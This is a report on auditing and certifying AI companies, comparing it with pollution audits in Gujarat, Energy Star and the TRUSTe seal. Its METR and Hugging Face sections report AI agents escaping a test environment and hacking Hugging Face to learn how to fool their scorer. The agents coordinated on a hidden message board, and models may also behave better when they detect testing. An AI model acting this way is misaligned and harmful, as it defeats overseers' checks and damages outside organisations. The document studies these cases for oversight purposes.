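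### How much can an audit rule out?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which state how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal information about that system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in the documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice, any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
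| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
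| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers call these cost estimates loose and very uncertain, but the cheapest audit would still cost about a thousand times the $300 yearly fee for Ethicality's badge.

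The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for finding out whether a company keeps the commitments in its framework. At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, read records of how it decided to release a model, and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. They can then say that the company followed its release rule in a particular case.

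Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would become feasible in the first half of the year, while levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and those organisations would gain work if companies took its advice. But the paper states that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, did not yet exist. It places METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report at the lowest level, even though it counts that review among the best examples so far.

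### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk, judging whether the evidence supports them. During the first review, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, and both organizations revised their documents.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions in ways that substantially contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR saw a draft of an internal review by another Anthropic team and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

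METR checked whether Anthropic had good reasons for its five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic had said. The fifth was labelled as protecting public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions, so readers of the public version can be fairly confident that the decisive evidence wasn't redacted.

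METR's ratings are more critical than its conclusion. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind 7 of the 15 claims it rated, though it agreed or mostly agreed with 14. The exception was Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests. METR was uncertain about this because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limits of what the model can do on its own, and relied mainly on a small survey of its employees.

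METR also learned things in private that weren't in the report. One experiment measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws. Anthropic had also used an automated scan to look for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that Anthropic had done a basic check of those by hand. Partly for this reason, METR downgraded one of its objections from significant to minor.

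A harsher review followed in May, when METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey and, in its summary, counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in a small survey, and anyone reading only the summary could not have noticed the mistake. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

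In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is very low, but a customer who read only that conclusion would miss most of what METR found. METR based some of its confidence on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that evidence before a release, when the company has to decide whether the model is safe enough.

### Checking a company against its own framework

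METR's reviews of the risk reports don't establish whether Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. That would take a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company does what its safety framework requires. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough to limit the risks. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

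Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of such a review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts and the like | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also how staff carry out procedures, and the technical systems |
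| Method | Apply the framework's text as it stands | Turn the text into a light list of controls | Turn the text into a comprehensive list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | It need not delay anything | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
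| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

After any of these reviews, a company could advertise that "an independent firm has reviewed our compliance". In the minimalist version, an accounting firm with little knowledge of frontier AI has reviewed the company's description of how it is organised, and the public doesn't learn the result.

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) are often mentioned because they have long experience with compliance work and confidential information. AI evaluation firms such as METR understand the models but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Hiring both kinds of firm fills these gaps, but it costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible if the review is wrong.

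Turning the text into controls means rewriting each promise as something a reviewer can check. If a framework promises "regular" tests of its safeguards, the reviewer has to accept almost any schedule unless they first agree with the company on what "regular" means. If they agree on monthly, the reviewer can ask for twelve test reports for the year and treat eleven as a failure. Some promises are too vague for this, and Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list them so that the company can make them more precise in the next version.

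A compliance review might also have helped with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said its extra safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. A reviewer with access to internal records could have checked whether OpenAI adopted that reading before testing the model or only after the safeguards became inconvenient.

Companies have a serious argument against giving outside reviewers access, because each reviewer is another way for secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. But banks and cloud providers routinely accept outside security reviews, and they reduce the risk by logging which files a reviewer opens, limiting what each person can see, and having reviewers read the most sensitive papers in a supervised room.

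### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of difficult hacking problems to test AI agents, systems that work on a task by themselves for long periods. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

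OpenAI itself disclosed some of the most embarrassing facts. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and OpenAI, as a customer, had asked it whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Three weeks before the reports, it had also revealed that the agents were using an improvised message board.

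The outside investigators established how large the attack was and why the agents took part. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and about 1,200 had used the message board, whereas people had previously believed that only one or two were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents were afraid the automatic scorer would notice their cheating, and that most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Many news reports had said that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, but within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. The motive matters for preventing a repeat, because a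 company that thought its agents wanted the answers might just lock the answers away.

Before July, OpenAI's published policies showed what kinds of protection the company intended to have, but not that hundreds of its agents could coordinate for days without setting off an alarm that staff acted on. A reviewer who only checked that a monitoring system existed would have missed this too. To find it, someone would have had to test the alarm, for instance by making an agent misbehave on purpose and timing the response.

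Anthropic reported a simpler gap between description and practice that same month. It found that some of its cybersecurity evaluations, described as offline, had been connected to the internet, and that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. An auditor reading the description would have recorded the evaluations as isolated, but a tester could have found the mistake in a minute by trying to load a web page from inside the test environment. To its credit, Anthropic found and disclosed the problem itself, but only after the break-ins had happened.

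The investigation of OpenAI was brief and its evidence was limited. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May. Three people couldn't read all the transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to analyse them, including one that had played a minor part in the attack. They also couldn't run experiments on the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down.

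Greenblatt explains that the agreement with OpenAI also ruled out several questions, including whether the company's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI can therefore say that independent experts investigated how its agents behaved, but it can't use their report as evidence that its security is now sound. Forlini notes that OpenAI hadn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

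METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would like independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it, and to ask how training and deployment led to the misbehaviour. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Who selects, pays and publishes?

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate and agreed the scope with them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients for their income. METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem because its standard policy is not to take payment from a company for an independent assessment, and it took none from OpenAI. It did use OpenAI's models for free during the investigation. The investigators estimated that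 this use was worth about $400,000, but it was a cost of doing the work, not income.

An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". METR published its criticism of Anthropic, and Anthropic has kept working with METR. Evaluators therefore don't always give in to this pressure, but the public can't see the criticisms they decided not to make.

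Companies can also have partial control over publication. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's description of the terms, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. Under such terms, METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion but may have to leave out the evidence that would convince a sceptic. To address this, METR states at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Other evaluators could easily do the same.

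Someone other than management could choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, is separate from the company's management and may request an outside review of its risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report*, in the newsletter thezvi (2026), notes that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. The arrangement is sensible, but it is still only a promise until the trust uses it.

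### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026 three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had fired them the week before. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three worked on safety or alignment and that two had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

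The researchers say OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he adds. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

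OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, said OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so, and declined to discuss details because they consider individual employment matters private.

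Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and each could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief investigators might share something the company hadn't cleared, and managers might treat such a mistake more harshly when a critic makes it. OpenAI could support its account by letting an independent person examine its investigation's findings in confidence.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make OpenAI's remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators. Homewood and colleagues had warned in 2025 that employees hold back if they fear retaliation or breaching a confidentiality agreement. They recommend that management explain exactly what staff may share with reviewers, and that reviewers interview staff privately. If OpenAI's rules were as clear as it says, publishing the part that covers evaluators would reassure both staff and evaluators.

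Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI included METR in its embedded assessments.

### Laws, an accord and a clearinghouse

California has begun to regulate evaluators. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, he also asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to let evaluators work inside their companies, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

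The answer to the second question could matter more than the registry, which helps customers find out who an evaluator is but doesn't stop a registered evaluator from doing a shallow audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits that are just for show. Both could be right, because the usefulness of a legal minimum depends on how much work it requires. A law that required level 2 access would give customers much more assurance than one that required "an independent audit".

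In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, several of the largest AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether their safety controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could meet the commitment with a long investigation and another with a narrow check by the firm that helped design its controls.

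Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her proposed remedies include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman already has these, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. Her criticism doesn't depend on her credibility, though, since anyone can check the accord for a definition. She also argues that assessors should disclose their commercial relationships before they start, and she discloses in her article that Schellman sells the services it discusses.

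More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked companies in a signed letter to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. A company would then gain less by dropping the most critical group.

A more radical proposal would take the choice of auditor away from the company. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh suggest that the US government create a clearinghouse between AI companies and their auditors. It would accredit the auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Siegel Singh compares the present arrangement to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around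 for the rating they wanted. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has also endorsed paying evaluators from a common pool.

The clearinghouse would handle selection and payment, but a company could still limit what the assigned auditor sees, as OpenAI did when it agreed the scope with METR and Redwood. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about the missing evidence, as financial auditors may do. Because the fee is optional, a company with something to hide could stay out unless customers or governments insisted on an audit through the clearinghouse. Few organisations can examine a frontier model yet, so random assignment might often pick one that has already worked for the company.

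Garcia and Siegel Singh propose an arrangement that AI companies have not yet tried. Researchers tested a similar one on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing who chose and paid the auditors.

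## Experiments on certifiers and auditors

An outsider who reads a favourable audit can't tell whether the auditor found no problems or found some and kept quiet. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year trial in Gujarat in which researchers could tell the difference, because they sent a second team to measure the same chimneys and waste pipes. The researchers ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator, and it covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

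### Audits in Gujarat before the trial

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court required plants likely to pollute heavily to file a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

The rules required members of an audit team to have relevant degrees and the team to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm had to give up a client after three consecutive years. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit. An AI certifier that advertised rules like these would probably look trustworthy.

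Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

### The new arrangement

The researchers put 233 plants under a new arrangement, chosen by lot, and left the other 240 under the old one.

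| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays whatever price it agrees with the auditor | A central pool pays a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges measure 20% of the readings again, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, auditors earn between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings match the colleges' |

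The researchers call the repeat measurements back-checks. The colleges took them using the same methods as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. The colleges had no reason to please the plants, because the rules didn't allow them to audit plants of this class.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old arrangement, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. This let the researchers compare false reporting in the two groups. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution at both groups of plants to see whether the plants themselves had changed.

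### False reports and pollution

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. If plants had been aiming for that range to save money on filters, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors seem to have written down a passing number without measuring anything.

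Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points. Under the new one, the overstatement was about 5 points, a drop of roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new arrangement. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and reported it more honestly when their terms of work changed. If the client chooses and pays a certifier, the certifier's qualifications are therefore weak evidence that its reports are accurate.

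The plants' pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), mostly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Among plants whose waste water got no further treatment, biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams, would still leave the average plant at nearly five times the limit.

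The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, probably because an accurate report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a reading slightly over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

The estimated drop in pollution is less certain than the estimate for false reports because it depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

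### Which change made the difference?

The trial can't answer this, because the researchers introduced random assignment, the fixed fee from a central pool and the back-checks together. They had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone:

- If nobody checks a well-paid auditor, the auditor can keep the extra money and still skip the measurements.
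- If an auditor faces checks but needs the plant's business next year, a reputation for leniency is still valuable.
- If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor will still cut corners.

The reward for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Auditors' pollution readings fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the reward began. But every auditor in the new arrangement became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. The researchers had also just shown each auditor how they would score accuracy, using that auditor's first-year readings, and this feedback alone may have made auditors more careful.

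Proposals to reform AI auditing often borrow only part of the package tested in the Gujarat trial. If the clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose went ahead without back-checks, the trial would only partly support it. The trial gives even less support to a common pool of money with no other changes.

The regulator in Gujarat adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved in 2012 random assignment, a set fee and repeat checks by academic auditors, and introduced them in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

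### The gasoline-powered alarm clock

Another way to test a certifier is to submit something that doesn't deserve a certificate. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, tested the government's label for energy-efficient products this way. Most manufacturers reported their own energy figures, and nobody verified them before the product got the label. The label was valuable because federal agencies had to favour labelled products and some buyers could claim tax credits or rebates.

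The investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone number. Energy Star accepted all four as partners within two weeks, without calling or visiting any of them, and gave them access to its logos before they had any certified products. The investigators then submitted 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected 2, and hadn't decided on the other 3 when the investigation ended.

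One of the certified products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its model name was "Black Gold", and the application described it as "surprisingly quiet". Officials later said that probably nobody had read the description, because the automated system that processed applications sent them for human review only if the energy figures looked odd.

Human review didn't always catch false claims. The investigators claimed that their dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on Energy Star's list. Energy Star asked them to confirm the figure and certified the dehumidifier after they did so by email. Real companies then asked to buy products from two of the invented manufacturers.

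Energy Star required independent verification for only 4 of the 20 products. It rejected a light bulb that lacked the required certification from an accredited laboratory, and a ventilating fan after officials asked the testing organisation named in the application, which had never tested it. But it certified a room air cleaner even though the investigators left out the file number of a required safety test and only said by email that the product met the standard. The company's website pictured the air cleaner as a space heater with a feather duster attached. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, was among those that got no answer.

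The requirement for a third-party test protected buyers only when somebody checked that the test had taken place. A customer can likewise check an AI supplier's certificate by asking the certifier which system it covers.

GAO's test shows that Energy Star would accept false claims. It doesn't show what share of labels in shops were false, because the investigators chose the 20 products themselves and made some deliberately absurd, so the 15 certificates they obtained aren't a measure of real manufacturers' behavior. GAO also didn't test the controls on products already on sale. Energy Star officials said they relied partly on manufacturers to test one another's products and report violations. Competitors' complaints had led to a dispute between the US Department of Energy and LG over how to test some of LG's refrigerators. A manufacturer can buy a competitor's refrigerator and measure how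 much electricity it uses, but an AI company can't inspect a competitor's procedures for approving a model.

### Stricter rules for Energy Star

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the label with the Department of Energy, was already planning stricter checks when GAO published its findings. EPA (2010) told manufacturers that from 1 January 2011 a certifier recognised by the agency would have to approve each new product before it could carry the label.

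EPA's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Certification Bodies* (2015) later set out the certifiers' duties in detail. Certifiers need accreditation, and every year they test some of the products they have already certified. The programme's *ENERGY STAR® Testing and Verification* page gives a target of at least 10% of basic models. Manufacturers pay for these tests but may not choose the unit tested, which the certifier should buy in a shop if possible. If a product fails, the certifier must tell EPA within two business days and may not warn the manufacturer first.

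These rules resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but they don't include random assignment or payment from a central pool. A manufacturer can still choose among the recognised certifiers, and its own laboratory may do the initial testing if the certifier supervises. GAO investigated before the rules took effect, so its results don't show whether the rules work.

### Do factory inspectors find less when the factory pays?

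Many Western brands hire inspectors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

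This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial's because researchers did not randomly assign who paid. Suppliers who pay for their own audits may have better factories, in which case a short list of violations could be accurate. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem only for differences the researchers can measure. Still, the result on payment points in the same direction as the Gujarat trial's, in a different industry and across dozens of countries.

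Auditors report more problems when they have more experience but fewer when they return to the same client, which creates a dilemma for AI companies and their evaluators. A developer's systems take time to understand, and an evaluator who was replaced every year would spend much of that year learning how they work. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors and suggest that longer assignments may suit complicated clients. A possible compromise is to keep the same evaluation firm for several years but change some of its team members.

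### Could back-checks work for AI?

Some claims about AI can be re-measured about as easily as smoke. If a developer reports a score on MASK, the honesty test in xAI's framework, a second team with the same model version and settings can repeat the test. An inspector can also arrive unannounced to check that a supposedly offline test environment is offline. For claims like these, a regulator could copy the Gujarat back-checks fairly closely.

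In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges followed the same standard procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their readings was strong evidence of false reporting. A gap between two AI evaluators is much harder to interpret, because there is no agreed way to test many important claims about AI safety. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help build a biological weapon, the one who found nothing may have been dishonest or just less skilled.

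Paying AI evaluators for accuracy is risky because nobody knows the true answer to some of their questions, such as whether a model could hide bad aims from its developer. METR and Anthropic disagreed about that question in 2026. A regulator could instead reward evaluators for reaching the same conclusions as their colleagues, but evaluators might then all run the same familiar tests and avoid reporting anything unusual.

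Surprise checks are also somewhat less useful for AI models than for factories. Plants in Gujarat knew when auditors were coming and could turn on their filters for the day, so unannounced back-checks made sense. But a model that can detect when it is being tested could behave well in a back-check even if its developer didn't know the check was coming.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, far more than the number of organisations able to examine a frontier model. Random assignment would work better in the wider market for AI badges and certificates, because that market has many more sellers and many of them make simpler claims.

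GAO's method avoids the measurement problem because the investigators know the right answer in advance. A consumer protection agency could invent a company and a chatbot, then apply for a commercial AI badge. If the badge seller approved the application, buyers would learn that the seller doesn't confirm that the product exists.

A similar method could test auditors who examine real systems. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. A regulator could have a developer train a test model to misbehave in one situation, or remove a required approval from a set of release records, and then see whether the auditor notices. An auditor who misses the planted fault has failed the test. Passing shows only that the auditor can find faults of that kind, and faults that arise by accident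 in a real model may be harder to spot.

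## Studies of self-declared labels

The researchers in Gujarat could randomly choose which plants got the stricter audit, but safety labels aren't assigned at random. Researchers who study labels already in use can compare companies with and without a label, or compare what a company declares with what it does. AI safety badges are too new for much of this research, but older labels for websites, data transfers, apps, hiring software and chemical plants have a longer record.

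### TRUSTe and BBBOnLine

From the late 1990s, TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on their sign-up and payment pages. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than other sites.

He took his measure of trustworthiness from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites and recorded what happened. The systems typed a new email address into each sign-up form they found and counted the messages that later arrived there. They also installed the programs a site offered, each on its own virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman applied these ratings to about half a million of the web's most visited sites, and did the same for BBBOnLine, a competing privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau:

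| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One site with the seal, Maxmoolah, promised "free" gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address got 485 messages a week.

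Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious site may gain many customers. If the certifier doesn't check applicants closely, dubious sites have a strong incentive to apply and are unlikely to be rejected.

A seal should make a shopper more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

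P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A shopper who knew this should have been slightly more suspicious of a site with the seal, although nearly 95% of the sites that carried it were trustworthy.

The share of seal holders that were untrustworthy seems to have grown over time. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, it was zero among the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998, 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse companies could then exploit because shoppers were slow to notice the change. He had no tests from those earlier years, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor visited.

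The 3.4% figure covers all 1,554 sites on TRUSTe's list, whereas the 5.4% figure covers only the 924 that were among the web's most visited. The rate for the full list is still higher than the 2.5% for sites without the seal, but less than twice as high.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said some of the worst examples had left the programme, and one was on its customer list only because of a database error. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepts that the two sets of criteria differ. TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict spyware or links to bad sites, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. His results therefore don't show that certified sites broke TRUSTe's privacy rules. But he argues that shoppers read a seal as a general sign of good conduct,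 and that TRUSTe's seal misled them in that sense.

Edelman also compared only sites with forms and downloads, which might fail more tests because they have more to test. Among these, sites with the TRUSTe seal still did worse, by a smaller but statistically significant margin.

BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on their privacy policies and practices. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for other sites, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. None of Edelman's regression estimates for BBBOnLine is statistically significant. He writes that the good result also holds among sites with forms or downloads, but the estimate for those sites is negative. His evidence for this seal is therefore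 much weaker than his evidence against the lax one.

BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, also struggled to attract members. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed to new applicants, while TRUSTe stayed in business.

### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008 but let clients keep describing it as a non-profit, in wording it had supplied.

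TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check. About 25 clients paying $7,999, the top annual fee Edelman reports, would have covered the settlement. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. Each violation of the order could cost TRUSTe up to $16,000, far more than it paid per missed check.

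The case concerned TRUSTe's own promises, so it doesn't show how many of the unchecked companies were mistreating their customers' data, and TRUSTe may not have known either. In guidance on the case, the FTC (2014) told businesses that seals are especially persuasive for "credence claims". Buyers can't easily check these claims even after buying the product, and most claims about AI safety are of this kind.

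### False claims of Safe Harbor membership

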